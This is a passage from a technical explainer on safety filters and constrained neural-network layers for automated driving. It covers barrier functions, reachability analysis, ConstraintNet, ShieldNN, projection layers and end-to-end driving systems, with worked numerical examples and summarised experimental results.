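This is the forward invariance described earlier, and it requires that some choice of commands can always keep the car inside the set. Hsu and colleagues note that such sets are easy to find. For example, all the states in which a car is parked without touching anything form one, because the car can stay there by never moving. Finding a set large enough to drive in is hard.

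Cruise control makes a simple example. Suppose the car should keep a headway of at least 1.8 seconds, so that

*h* = gap − 1.8 s × speed.

The car is travelling at 25 m/s, 50 m behind another at a steady 20 m/s. Then *h* = 50 − 45 = 5 m. The gap is shrinking by 5 metres per second, and each 1 m/s² of acceleration raises the required headway distance by 1.8 metres per second. With acceleration *u*,

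d*h*/d*t* = −5 − 1.8*u*.

With a decay rate of 0.5 per second, *h* may fall by at most 2.5 metres per second. The condition −5 − 1.8*u* ≥ −2.5 gives *u* ≤ −1.39, so the car has to brake at about 1.4 m/s² or harder.

The decay rate determines how early the filter intervenes. The next table gives the highest acceleration the filter allows at the same two speeds, when the car's own upper limit is 2 m/s².

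| Gap | *h* | γ = 0.2 per second | γ = 0.5 per second | γ = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 15 m | −1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 55 m | 10 m | −1.7 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 m | 5 m | −2.2 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 45 m | 0 m | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

All three settings put the same limit on the command at the edge of the safe states, where *h* is zero, but they differ in how early the car starts to slow down. A low decay rate spreads the braking over a longer distance, while a high one leaves the network's commands unchanged until late. The decay rate γ also has an upper limit, because a real controller acts in steps. Hsu and colleagues require it to be below one divided by the step length, which is 10 per second for a car that updates its command every tenth of a second. Above that, *h* could become negative within a single step.

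To choose a command, the filter solves a quadratic program, which means finding the smallest value of a squared quantity under linear constraints. In the cruise-control example, it picks the acceleration *u* that minimises

½(*u* − *u*_des)²

subject to −5 − 1.8*u* + 0.5*h* ≥ 0 and −4 ≤ *u* ≤ 2, where *u*_des is the network's command. If the network outputs 0.5, the car receives −1.4. If the network outputs −2, the condition already holds and the command passes unchanged. This is the projection described earlier, onto a safe set that the filter recalculates at each step.

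When a command includes both steering and acceleration, the "nearest" safe command depends on how the engineer weighs changes in one against changes in the other. The choice of weights can therefore determine whether the filter brakes or steers. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, set the weights so that changing the acceleration by 1 m/s² counts as much as changing the steering rate by about 0.32 radians per second.

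### When no permitted command is left

The barrier condition guarantees safety only if the car can brake hard enough to meet it. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is 54 m behind another travelling at a steady 20 m/s, so its headway is exactly 1.8 seconds and *h* is zero. The gap is closing at 10 m/s, and the condition requires braking at 5.6 m/s² or harder. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s², no command meets the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution. Braking at 4 m/s² would still avoid a crash, since the car would slow to 20 m/s after closing 12.5 m of the gap, leaving over 40 m. But the filter no longer guarantees safety, and the programmer has to decide what the car does next.

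This choice of *h* can be unsafe at high speeds, because a headway grows in proportion to speed while stopping distance grows with its square. Suppose a car with the same brakes approaches a stationary vehicle at 35 m/s (126 km/h), and the decay rate is 0.5 per second. The filter lets the network hold its speed until the gap is 133 m, where *h* is 70 m and may fall by 35 metres per second. Stopping from 35 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 153 m, so even if the car brakes fully as soon as the filter intervenes, it hits the vehicle at about 13 m/s.

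Xu and colleagues call this condition "myopic" because it applies only to the next step. They call any function that is non-negative in safe states a candidate barrier function. A barrier function is valid if a permitted command exists in every state where the function is non-negative. They write that no general method produces valid barrier functions when commands have limits, so engineers often use candidates without a guarantee that a permitted command will exist.

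A filter can also fail because the command it controls has no effect on the danger. Hunter and Enyioha (2026), in *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing*, use a quadratic program to filter the commands of a network that steers a simulated model racing car. Their *h* is the shortest distance to a wall in the laser scan, minus a margin of at most 10 cm. In their formula, steering affects this distance in proportion to the sine of the wall's direction. If the nearest wall is straight ahead, the sine is zero, so steering makes no difference and the program has a solution only if the wall is far enough away. Hunter and Enyioha acknowledge that their filter lacks the usual guarantee of forward invariance, and claim only that it limits how fast the measured distance shrinks at each moment.

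### Looking ahead to a full stop

The most thorough remedy is to calculate in advance every state from which the car can stay safe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis treats this as a game between the controller, which tries to avoid a collision, and an opponent that chooses the worst possible disturbances. A computer works backwards step by step from the collision states to give each state *x* a value *V*(*x*), the smallest safety margin the car would reach if both sides played perfectly. The car can stay safe from exactly those states where *V* is zero or more.

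This gives the least restrictive filter. It passes any command after which *V* stays at zero or more under the worst disturbance, and otherwise applies the best available escape manoeuvre. In simple cases, a formula gives the safe set. For a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, it is the condition *v*² ≤ 2*bd* from the first section. For two cars at 30 m/s, where the front one may brake at 8 m/s² and the rear one at 4 m/s², the required gap is 56 m. The RSS distance for the same brakes is 103 m, and almost half of it allows for the one-second reaction time.

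*V* generally has no formula, so the computer has to store it on a grid. For a car following another in a single lane, the grid needs three variables (the gap and the two speeds), and with 100 values for each it has a million points. Xu and colleagues use five variables to describe a vehicle that can steer, so two such vehicles need ten variables and a grid of 10²⁰ points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables. Neural networks can approximate *V* for larger problems, but Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter built on such a network has no guarantee of its own.

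The filter from the first section needs less computation. Before it passes a command, it simulates one stored fallback manoeuvre, such as full braking to a standstill. If the simulation ends in a collision, the filter applies the fallback instead, which is sure to work because the filter checked it one step earlier. When the road surface or the behaviour of other vehicles is uncertain, the simulation has to cover every position the car could reach, rather than a single path.

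The better the fallback, the more freedom the network has. If the only fallback is to brake in a straight line, the car must slow for a wall that it could easily steer around. Borquez and Fisac gave a simulated racing car three stored fallbacks: braking with the wheels straight, at full left lock or at full right lock. Their filter measures the clearance along the best of the three. On tracks with sharper corners than the network had trained on, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter. With a filter it never crashed, as long as the tyres had the grip that Borquez and Fisac had assumed.

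A plain check of the fallback is abrupt, since it changes nothing until the last moment and then applies full braking. Xu and colleagues combine it with a barrier function. Their *h* is the smallest clearance that would occur if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route, starting now. In a single lane with a stationary obstacle, this is the room left over after a full stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*.

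The filter requires *h* to keep at least a set fraction of its value at each step. If the car brakes fully, *h* does not change, because the distance the car travels and the reduction in its stopping distance cancel out. Full braking therefore always satisfies the condition, so if the car starts with a permitted command and uses one at each step, it will have one at every later step. Control theorists call this recursive feasibility.

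The table compares three filters for a car travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary vehicle, with a braking limit of 4 m/s². The network commands an acceleration of 0, which holds the car's speed. The controller acts every 0.1 s, and the barrier based on stopping distance must keep at least 80% of its value at each step. Each row is a separate situation.

| Gap | Headway barrier, γ = 0.5 per second | Check of stored braking manoeuvre | Barrier based on stopping distance |
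|---|---|---|---|
| 95 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 m | −1.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 85 m | −2.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 80 m | no permitted command | −4 | −3.4 |

The car needs 78 m to stop, so it can still stop at a gap of 80 m, but no command satisfies the headway barrier there. The stored manoeuvre works but applies its braking all at once. The third filter reaches nearly the same braking in stages.

Xu and colleagues tested their filter in simulation on maps of a real roundabout and a real junction, with up to 16 vehicles at a time. They first tried to get safe behaviour from training alone, by penalising networks for leaving too little room to stop. These networks had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the map they were trained on and 0.59 on the other. In separate tests with deliberately undertrained networks, the filter prevented every collision on both maps, while the existing filters they compared it with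 collided, lost their guarantee or used full braking far more often.

The proof of this result assumes that all vehicles cooperate, broadcast their positions and routes without delay, and move exactly as a simple model predicts. Human drivers do not broadcast their routes, so with people on the road, the filter would again need RSS-style assumptions about what they might do, and stopping distances that allow for it.

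### The general condition for a safety filter

Hsu and colleagues show that all these methods share one structure, and they state the conditions for any of them to work. A filter has three parts. The fallback π gives a safe manoeuvre for each state. The monitor Δ assigns a number to each pair of state and command. The intervention φ turns the network's command into the one the car receives.

If Δ(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0, the monitor must guarantee that the car is not in a collision now and that, after command *u*, the fallback can keep it safe for all later time under every disturbance the engineers have allowed for. The monitor may also give a negative value for a harmless command and reject it, which makes the filter more conservative but no less safe.

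The intervention must then keep the fallback available. For every command *u* that the network might output,

if Δ(*x*, π(*x*)) ≥ 0, then Δ(*x*, φ(*x*, *u*)) ≥ 0.

The theorem requires that whenever the fallback would pass the monitor's check, the command sent to the car passes it too. If this holds and the fallback passes at the start, the car stays safe from then on, whatever the network outputs. Borquez and Fisac state an assumption that the theorem leaves implicit, which is that any command that passes the check leads to a state where the fallback passes again. Otherwise, the guarantee could fail at the next step.

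A filter can satisfy the condition without using its fallback, as long as the fallback remains available. The check of a stored manoeuvre meets the condition because the filter passes a command only if the check succeeds, and otherwise applies the fallback. The headway barrier does not meet it when the brakes are weak. In the example at 35 m/s, its monitor would allow the car to hold its speed 140 m from a stationary vehicle, although braking alone cannot stop the car in less than 153 m. The safety cages prevented every crash in their tests, but they have no verified fallback, so the theorem does not apply to them.

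The disturbances that engineers allow for include the behaviour of other drivers. Hsu and colleagues describe two ways to avoid assuming the worst of everyone. An adaptive filter uses observations of a driver to narrow the range of behaviour it allows for, but it generally loses the guarantee for all later time unless engineers add further assumptions about people. A probabilistic filter accepts a small chance of failure. Hsu and colleagues consider this better suited to a robot vacuum cleaner than to a car, because the most dangerous events on the road are often the rare ones that such a filter is allowed to neglect. They expect engineers and regulators to make it a priority to decide which assumptions about other people are acceptable. In the RSS example, raising the assumed braking of the car ahead from 8 to 10 m/s² adds 11 m to the 103 m gap.

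## Limits built into the network

A safety filter corrects a network's command after the network has chosen it. A third approach is to build the safe set into the network's last layer, so that no input or learned weights can produce a command outside it. Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues propose this in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* as an alternative to a second algorithm that monitors the network and intervenes. The safe set can come from the same sources as a filter's, such as RSS or a barrier function.

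The main argument for building the bound into the network is that training can then search for the best driving the bound permits. A network trained without the bound may learn to give commands that a filter later has to change. Some supporters also want to avoid the optimisation problem that many filters solve at every step.

### Squashing functions with moving limits

The simplest construction takes the network's last value, its raw output *z*, and passes it through a squashing function such as tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. A second step stretches the result to fit the safe interval. For an acceleration between *a*_min and *a*_max, the command is

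*a* = *a*_min + (*a*_max − *a*_min)(tanh *z* + 1)/2.

The factor (tanh *z* + 1)/2 always lies between 0 and 1, so the command stays within the limits whatever the value of *z*. Networks with fixed limits have long used this formula. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a project of KU Leuven and Ford, recalculate the limits from the traffic situation at every step. (If a network instead picks from a list of commands, engineers can simply remove the unsafe ones from the list.)

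When the limits change, a squashing layer changes every command, whereas a filter changes only unsafe ones. In the earlier example, a car travels at 25 m/s towards a stationary vehicle, and the barrier based on stopping distance sets the limits. With the full interval of −4 to 2 m/s², a raw output of 0.35 holds the car's speed.

| Gap | Safe interval | Filter, if the network commands 0 | Squashing layer, if the raw output is 0.35 |
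|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | −4 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 m | −4 to −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| 80 m | −4 to −3.4 | −3.4 | −3.6 |

At 90 m, braking at 0.2 m/s² would be enough, but the squashing layer brakes at 1.5 m/s². The network has to learn to raise its raw output as the interval narrows. Adding moving limits of this kind to a finished network would distort commands that were already safe, so engineers have to retrain it. De Cooman and colleagues also tried a version that ties one command, such as zero acceleration, to the same raw output whatever the limits. This works only if that command is always safe, and zero acceleration is unsafe in the last two rows.

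De Cooman and colleagues trained their networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out commands in a simulator and adjusts towards those that earn a higher score. This normally involves adding random variations to the network's commands, which can be dangerous. The researchers drew the variations from a distribution cut off at the limits, so the commands tried during training also stayed inside the safe interval.

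In tests of the method on a simulated three-lane motorway, the network chose a target speed and a position across the road. The limits were a maximum safe speed and a range of safe positions, calculated from worst-case assumptions about the other cars. Each version of the network was trained ten times. The networks with limits never crashed, even before they had learned anything. Networks that only received penalties for dangerous actions still crashed occasionally after long training, and their performance took about 800,000 training steps to level off, compared with 200,000 for the networks with limits.

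These results are good evidence that a bound helps a network learn. De Cooman and colleagues did not test a network with a separate filter, so the results don't show whether the bound should be built into the network or placed in a filter.

### ConstraintNet

An interval is enough for one command, but steering and braking share the same tyre grip, so the safe set for the pair is a two-dimensional shape. ConstraintNet, a design by Brosowsky and colleagues, handles any convex polygon (a shape with straight edges and no dents) and the equivalent shapes in more dimensions.

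The network produces one raw output *z*_i for each corner *v*_i of the polygon. A standard function called softmax turns these into weights,

*p*_i = e^(*z*_i) / (e^(*z*_1) + … + e^(*z*_M)),

which are all positive and sum to one. The command *u* is the weighted average of the corners, *p*_1*v*_1 + … + *p*_M*v*_M.

The proof that this average is safe takes two lines. Each edge of the polygon stands for a condition *a*·*u* ≤ *b*, and every corner meets it. Therefore

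*a*·*u* = Σ *p*_i(*a*·*v*_i) ≤ Σ *p*_i*b* = *b*.

Suppose a car may accelerate sideways at up to 3 m/s² in either direction, brake at up to 4 or speed up at up to 2, and that using part of one limit leaves proportionately less of the others. The safe set is then a diamond with these four limits as its corners. If the network puts a weight of 0.5 on full braking, 0.4 on the right-hand corner and 0.05 on each of the other two, the car brakes at 1.9 m/s² while accelerating to the right at 1.05. Other weights can produce any other point inside the diamond. The car can get arbitrarily close to a corner but never reach it, because no weight is ever exactly one.

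Brosowsky and colleagues also feed a description of the safe set into the network as an extra input. Without it, the network would produce the same weights for the same scene under different limits, so the command would shift with the limits, as it did in the table above.

The idea came from industry. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), most of them at Porsche, reported in an earlier paper of the same title that they had applied for a German patent on it. De Cooman and colleagues applied for a European patent on their motorway driving system.

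### The car-following test

Brosowsky and colleagues tested ConstraintNet on the vehicle-following part of adaptive cruise control. The network received the distance to the vehicle ahead, along with the speeds and accelerations, and had to keep a 2-second time gap. The upper limit on acceleration came from a calculation similar to RSS but with less strict assumptions. It extrapolated the front vehicle's motion and required that the car could still brake in time, within limits on deceleration and jerk. The lower limit followed ISO 15622.

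They compared three controllers, each trained for a million steps in simulated traffic that included stop-and-go driving and vehicles cutting in. They trained each controller six times and tested the result of each run on 100 episodes of up to five minutes. The gap error is the average squared difference between the gap and the 2-second target, and the discomfort score combines squared acceleration and squared jerk.

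| Controller | Episodes ending in a crash | Gap error | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstraintNet | 0% | 1.1 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.7% | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary network, clipped to the same limits | 0% | 4.8 | 1.52 |

Both bounded controllers avoided crashes, but the clipped one drove much worse. Its gap was typically off by 2.2 seconds, compared with about 1 second for ConstraintNet (both figures come from taking square roots). The difference in crashes is less certain, since 0.7% of 600 episodes is only about four. Six hundred episodes without a crash show only that the crash rate is below one in 200, at 95% confidence.

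The limits also did not rule out every collision. Brosowsky and colleagues write that a vehicle cutting in closely could still cause one in rare cases. Brosowsky's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, uses an extension of RSS to derive safe sets that formally exclude rear-end collisions. Because that guarantee comes from the safe sets, a filter with the same sets would also provide it.

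This experiment controlled only acceleration, so it did not use ConstraintNet's ability to handle polygons. For an interval, which has two corners, the softmax average equals the tanh formula with *z* replaced by half the difference between the two raw outputs. The result is therefore evidence for squashing layers with moving limits in general, provided the network receives the limits as an input.

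### Projection as a layer

ConstraintNet needs the corners of the safe set, but a barrier function gives conditions that the command must meet. A projection layer uses these conditions directly. In each forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into a command, the layer finds the permitted command nearest to the network's raw output. A barrier-function filter solves the same quadratic program, but the projection layer takes part in training, so the network can adjust to the corrections.

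Training uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the network's score. Calculating it means working through every layer, including the projection. The usual method for the projection solves a system of linear equations for each quadratic program. If one training step simulates 64 trips of 100 time steps each, it has to solve 6,400 quadratic programs and 6,400 systems of equations.

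BarrierNet, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues published in 2023, is a well-known design of this type for robots. It also learns some components of the barrier condition. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, describe its training as complex and resource-intensive. They add that the robot must still solve a quadratic program at every step after training.

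In *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for training. Their layer finds the projection by repeating two simple operations until the answer stops changing. To get the gradient, they differentiate only the last repetition. This gradient is approximate, but they prove that it still leads training in a useful direction under certain assumptions about the network and the task.

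The memory saving is larger for larger problems. For 100 simulated quadcopters avoiding obstacles and each other, training took 1.6 GB of main memory, while the standard method took 33 GB, more than the 16 GB available on the graphics card. For a single vehicle with four state variables, training took 1.5 GB, compared with 2.0 GB for the standard method, but the standard method brought the vehicle closer to its goal. A filter for one car and a few neighbours is more similar in size to the single-vehicle problem, so memory use in training is a weak reason on its own to avoid projection layers in such a filter.

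Running time is a more serious concern. Brosowsky and colleagues compared ConstraintNet with a projection layer on a task unrelated to driving. The networks had to locate the nose in photographs of faces, with the predicted position restricted to a given triangle. ConstraintNet took 34 seconds to process the test images, and the projection layer took 296. The same network without any constraint took 33 seconds.

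### Layers with a direct formula

A layer can avoid the optimisation if engineers work out the safe commands beforehand. *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) does this for steering around a stationary obstacle. Its barrier function keeps the car at least 4 metres from the obstacle's centre, or 7.7 metres if the car is pointing straight at it. For each direction of the car relative to the obstacle, the safe steering angles form an interval, and a program verifies in advance that this interval is never empty.

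During driving, ShieldNN takes the maximum of the steering command and the lower limit, then the minimum of that result and the upper limit. Rectified linear units, a common type of artificial neuron, can calculate a maximum or a minimum exactly, so the correction is itself a small neural network that engineers can attach to any driving network as extra layers.

Ferlez and colleagues tested ShieldNN in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a curved road with stationary pedestrians placed at random. A network trained without pedestrians hit one in 99.5% of 200 runs, compared with 0.5% when ShieldNN was attached. The researchers attribute the remaining collision to differences between the simulated car and the simple vehicle model used in their proof.

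ShieldNN's simplicity makes its corrections severe. Its limits don't depend on distance, so Ferlez and colleagues calculate them for the closest permitted position and apply them further away as well. The limits don't depend on speed either, and ShieldNN never brakes. Under the researchers' formula, a car pointing straight at the obstacle must turn its front wheels by 42 to 45 degrees, where 45 is the maximum. Steering away from a pedestrian also often means steering towards the side of the road. By the end of training with pedestrians, the network that trained with ShieldNN hit the kerb in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% for the one without it.

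Zhao and colleagues offer a more general layer for safe sets with straight edges. A raw command that meets every condition passes unchanged. Otherwise, the layer calculates one point on each condition's boundary and the points where boundaries meet, discards any that break another condition, and picks the nearest remaining point. With two commands and six conditions, there are at most 21 points to check, and each has a direct formula. An extra learned output can shift points along a boundary, so the network can influence where the corrected command lies.

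The network also learns the barrier function's decay rate γ, which can vary from state to state. This does not weaken the guarantee, since γ has no effect at the boundary of the safe set.

In the main test, a point moved towards a goal among three obstacles, and the controllers had to stay close to an unsafe target command. The cost measured how far their commands departed from it.

| Controller | Cost | Running time for the test |
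|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program, γ = 0.1 | 1095 | 14.5 s |
| Quadratic program, γ = 10 | 379 | 13.6 s |
| Quadratic program that can adjust γ, starting from 0.1 | 574 | 13.3 s |
| Zhao and colleagues' layer, learned γ | 226 | 11.3 s |

None of these four violated a condition. A network with no safety layer, trained only with penalties for violations, broke the conditions in 2.7% of cases but ran the test in 0.44 seconds. The direct formula took about a sixth less time than the best fixed quadratic program, but about 26 times as long as the network with no safety layer. The times come from research code on a data-centre graphics card, so the ranking could differ on a car's computer.

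The lower cost is more interesting than the time, although the cost varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 95). Much of the advantage may come from the learned decay rate, since raising a fixed γ from 0.1 to 10 cut the cost by two thirds. In a real car, a learned rate would also have to stay within the upper limit that Hsu and colleagues set for controllers that act in steps, because the proof by Zhao and colleagues assumes continuous control.

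Zhao and colleagues also tested their layer on a simulated aircraft that had to stay out of forbidden areas, and the layer met every condition again, but they did not test it on a car.

### Why gradients vanish at the boundary

Projection and clipping send many raw outputs to the same command. If the upper limit is 2 m/s², then raw outputs of 3, 5 and 50 all give 2. Suppose the network outputs 5 in a situation where an acceleration of 1 m/s² would be best. Lowering the output to 4.9 doesn't change how the car drives, so the score stays the same, the gradient is zero, and training on this situation doesn't lower the output.

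With two commands, part of the gradient disappears if the raw pair lies beyond one edge of the safe set. Training can still move the corrected pair along that edge, but not away from it. Beyond a corner, the whole gradient can vanish, because every small change to the raw pair may be corrected back to the same corner.

Squashing functions have a milder version of the problem. They map each raw output to a different command, but near a limit those commands are almost identical. The next table shows this for an interval from −4 to 2 m/s².

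| Raw output *z* | Acceleration | Change in acceleration per unit change in *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.004 |

The training signal is about 750 times weaker at a raw output of 4 than at 0. A network that has wrongly learned to output full acceleration would therefore be slow to correct. This does no harm when the limit is the right command, such as full braking in an emergency.

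Engineers can add a penalty that grows with the distance between the raw output and the safe set. This penalty moves the output toward the safe set even where the score is flat. Zhao and colleagues used such a penalty for the networks they compared with their own.

The approximation by Li and colleagues also helps, although they introduced it to save computation. For one command and one active limit, the exact gradient is zero, but their formula keeps a share of the incoming gradient proportional to 1/(1 + *a*²), where *a* multiplies the command in the condition. In the earlier cruise-control example, *a* is 1.8, which gives about a quarter. If a command away from the limit would score better, the remaining gradient pushes the raw output back towards the safe set.

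It is less clear how much the problem matters in practice. In the face-image test, the projection layer needed fewer passes through the training data than ConstraintNet, and its final error was only 9% higher. Those networks learned from labelled examples, so training moved the output towards a known answer inside the triangle. Reinforcement learning has no labelled answers, so a network could stay stuck for longer.

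### Training with the bound or adding it afterwards

Engineers can attach or remove ShieldNN at any time, which allows a direct comparison. Ferlez and colleagues trained three networks and tested each with and without it. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the car hit a pedestrian.

| How the network trained | Tested without ShieldNN | Tested with ShieldNN |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians, no ShieldNN | 99.5% | 0.5% |
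| Pedestrians, no ShieldNN | 8.5% | 0% |
| Pedestrians and ShieldNN | 44% | 0% |

The network earned 28% more reward over the same number of episodes when it trained with ShieldNN, because fewer episodes ended early in a collision. But it also learned less about avoiding pedestrians, because ShieldNN was already doing that. When ShieldNN was removed after training, the network hit five times as many pedestrians as one that had trained without it. When Ferlez and colleagues moved the pedestrians slightly, the collision rates without ShieldNN rose to 60% for the network that had trained with it and 34% for the one that had not.

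For collisions with pedestrians, adding the bound after training worked as well as training with it, and the network was safer on its own. This matters if the bound can fail, because a car with two partly independent protections is safer than one whose network depends on the bound.

The case for training with the bound depends more on how well the network drives. Zhao and colleagues show a network with a filter added after training that heads into a gap between two obstacles and gets stuck, because the filter reacts too late to redirect it. Their own network, trained with the conditions, went around. They report that networks with an added filter got stuck more often in general, but give no figures.

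The clipped controller in the car-following test also drove badly, but the experiment cannot show why, because Brosowsky and colleagues do not specify whether it was trained with the clip in place. If the clip was added after training, the jerky driving suggests that a late bound disrupts behavior the network has already learned. If the clip was there during training, the vanishing gradient is a more likely cause.

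Engineers can also combine the approaches by training the network on a filter's corrections, as Kuutti and colleagues did with their safety cages. The network then learns to brake by itself, and the filter remains separate.

### Shared hardware, shared inputs and divided safe sets

A bound in the last layer normally runs on the same computer as the rest of the network, so a memory fault, a software bug or a damaged file could disable both. openpilot's panda would still apply its limits because it is a separate circuit board.

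Engineers can test the simpler layers like any other program and run them on a second processor. ConstraintNet's last layer, for example, is a short fixed formula with no learned parameters. Engineers can also keep the layer for training and have a separate board check that each command lies in the safe set. If the layer and the board use the same limits, the board will intervene only when something has gone wrong.

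Separate hardware does not help if both parts rely on the same faulty measurement. Suppose the camera software misses a stationary lorry. The computed safe interval then allows acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and the network receives no input that would make it brake. An external filter has the same weakness unless it has its own sensors, so the problem affects most situation-dependent bounds.

A built-in layer can also hide that no safe command exists. If a barrier function requires harder braking than the car can manage, the squashing formula still returns a number between the two contradictory limits, whereas a quadratic program has no solution and the software can switch to a fallback. Engineers who use the formula have to add a check that the lower limit is below the upper one.

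Safe sets with a gap are the hardest to build into a network. In the earlier example of the lorry at the junction, a weighted average of two safe commands, −3 and 1 m/s², can fall anywhere in the unsafe range between them. De Cooman and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit, and give the example of an obstacle that a car can pass on the left or right but not through the middle.

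Brosowsky and colleagues suggest dividing such a set into convex pieces. The network would propose and score one command in each piece, and the car would carry out the highest-scoring one. At the junction, it might propose −3.5 with a score of 0.6 and 1.5 with a score of 0.4, so the car would brake.

Each proposal is safe when the network makes it, but a different one may score highest a tenth of a second later. The car could then switch back and forth between stopping and going until it can no longer do either safely. To prevent this, engineers would have to recalculate the pieces of the safe set at every step and remove any option that is no longer safe, or make the car keep to its first choice.

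## End-to-end driving systems with and without a separate checker

The methods so far all need someone to write down which commands are safe. Supporters of end-to-end driving, in which one learned model turns sensor data into a path or commands, doubt that anyone can do this well enough for ordinary streets. They prefer to train the model on enough driving that it learns good judgement. Some companies use similar models but add a separate checker, which can reject a path before the car follows it.

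### The case for relying on training

On 25 October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, explained on X why the company objects to dividing driving into separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. According to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Tesla thinks this division makes the system cumbersome and limits what it can do. If a perception module passes on only a list of vehicles, people and lanes, for example, the planner receives no information about anything else.

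Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* describes Elluswamy's example of a car that can either drive through a puddle or go round it by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. The better choice depends on how deep the water looks and how far the other lane is clear, and a programmer would need a rule for every combination. Elluswamy argues that a network trained on human driving learns how people weigh these factors. The blog post *Introduction* quotes his general claim that human values are very hard to codify and easier to learn from data.

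Wayve, a British company that sells an end-to-end system to carmakers, also has a commercial reason to avoid hand-written limits tuned to one car and one country. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve wants to supply many manufacturers and cannot build a separate network for each application. It therefore needs one large model that generalises.

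Companies with a product to sell make these arguments, but research supports part of them. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving network at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. The same network controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian, and it learned from all of their experience over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. It learned to merge in turn and make multi-point turns around an accident without scripted scenarios or examples of human driving. In one test, it briefly entered the oncoming lane to escape an accelerating tailgater, which a rule against entering that lane would have prevented.

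A model trained to imitate people can fail to learn skills that appear too rarely in its training data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of one end-to-end model near a car that slows to a stop. The version trained on recorded driving had seen too few of the moments before a stop and never learned to slow down and avoid the car. The version trained by self-play slowed down and avoided it. In collisions, the average speed was 5.27 m/s for the imitation version and 1.95 m/s for the self-play version. The imitation version scored better on the hardest tests, which the paper attributes to a less safe driving style.

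Supporters also want engineers to judge safety by measured behaviour. A proof about a bound covers only the situations its assumptions describe. The number of crashes per kilometre also includes crashes involving faulty sensors, odd junctions and drivers who break the rules. IUK Business Connect describes a British project involving Wayve that aims to build such evidence and to develop safety methods that transfer from one operational design domain to another.

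In Gigaflow's long-distance test, the network averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The comparison favours the network, because every other road user in the test was a copy of it, set to prioritise safety. The simulator also supplied the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so the network did not have to detect them in camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that someone must transfer such a network to a real car before claims can be made about real roads.

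### What limits these cars keep

Driving systems that rely on training for judgement can still have fixed limits. Tesla's FSD has a fixed margin by which it may exceed the speed limit, and the UN rules for driver assistance cap sideways acceleration unless regulators grant an exemption. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* describes a package that combines Wayve's driving model with a Qualcomm chip and active safety systems. Automatic emergency braking, the usual example of an active safety system, acts as a kind of filter because it can brake when the driver or the driving software does not.

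Driving errors are more dangerous when no one supervises the car. A summary of Elluswamy's keynote, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), reports him saying that Tesla runs robotaxis in Austin with no safety driver. It also describes FSD as an end-to-end network that uses only cameras, without radar, lidar or detailed maps. In such a car, a separate checker would have to use the same cameras as the network to detect surrounding traffic.

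### Penalties instead of prohibitions

Gigaflow's network had something like rules. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning and subtracted points from its score for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk. They randomly varied the size of each penalty for each simulated driver, and gave the network the sizes for the vehicle it was controlling as input.

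This produced a range of drivers from a single network. Some were cautious, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Because of this mix, the network had to cope with bad driving by others. After training, engineers can choose a cautious driver by setting the penalties high. If they lower the penalty for running red lights, the network becomes more likely to run them to reach its goal.

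Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a similar system on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use it on a real car. In their scoring rules, the weight *C* differs between drivers.

| Event | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Reaching the next waypoint on the route | +0.25 |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −*C*, with *C* from 0 to 1 |
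| Hitting another vehicle at *v* m/s | −*C*(1 + 0.1*v*), with *C* from 0 to 1 |
| Each tenth of a second above 3 m/s² | −*C*, with *C* from 0 to 0.01 |

A driver with a red-light weight of 0.1 gains from running the light whenever waiting would lose it a waypoint. At the maximum weight of 1, it gains only if waiting would lose it more than four waypoints. The higher penalty makes the violation rarer but does not remove the incentive in every case.

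The same holds for risk. Suppose a manoeuvre gains *g* points but has a probability *p* of ending in a collision, which costs a penalty *P* and also forfeits future rewards *F*. The manoeuvre raises the expected score if

*p* < *g*/(*P* + *F*).

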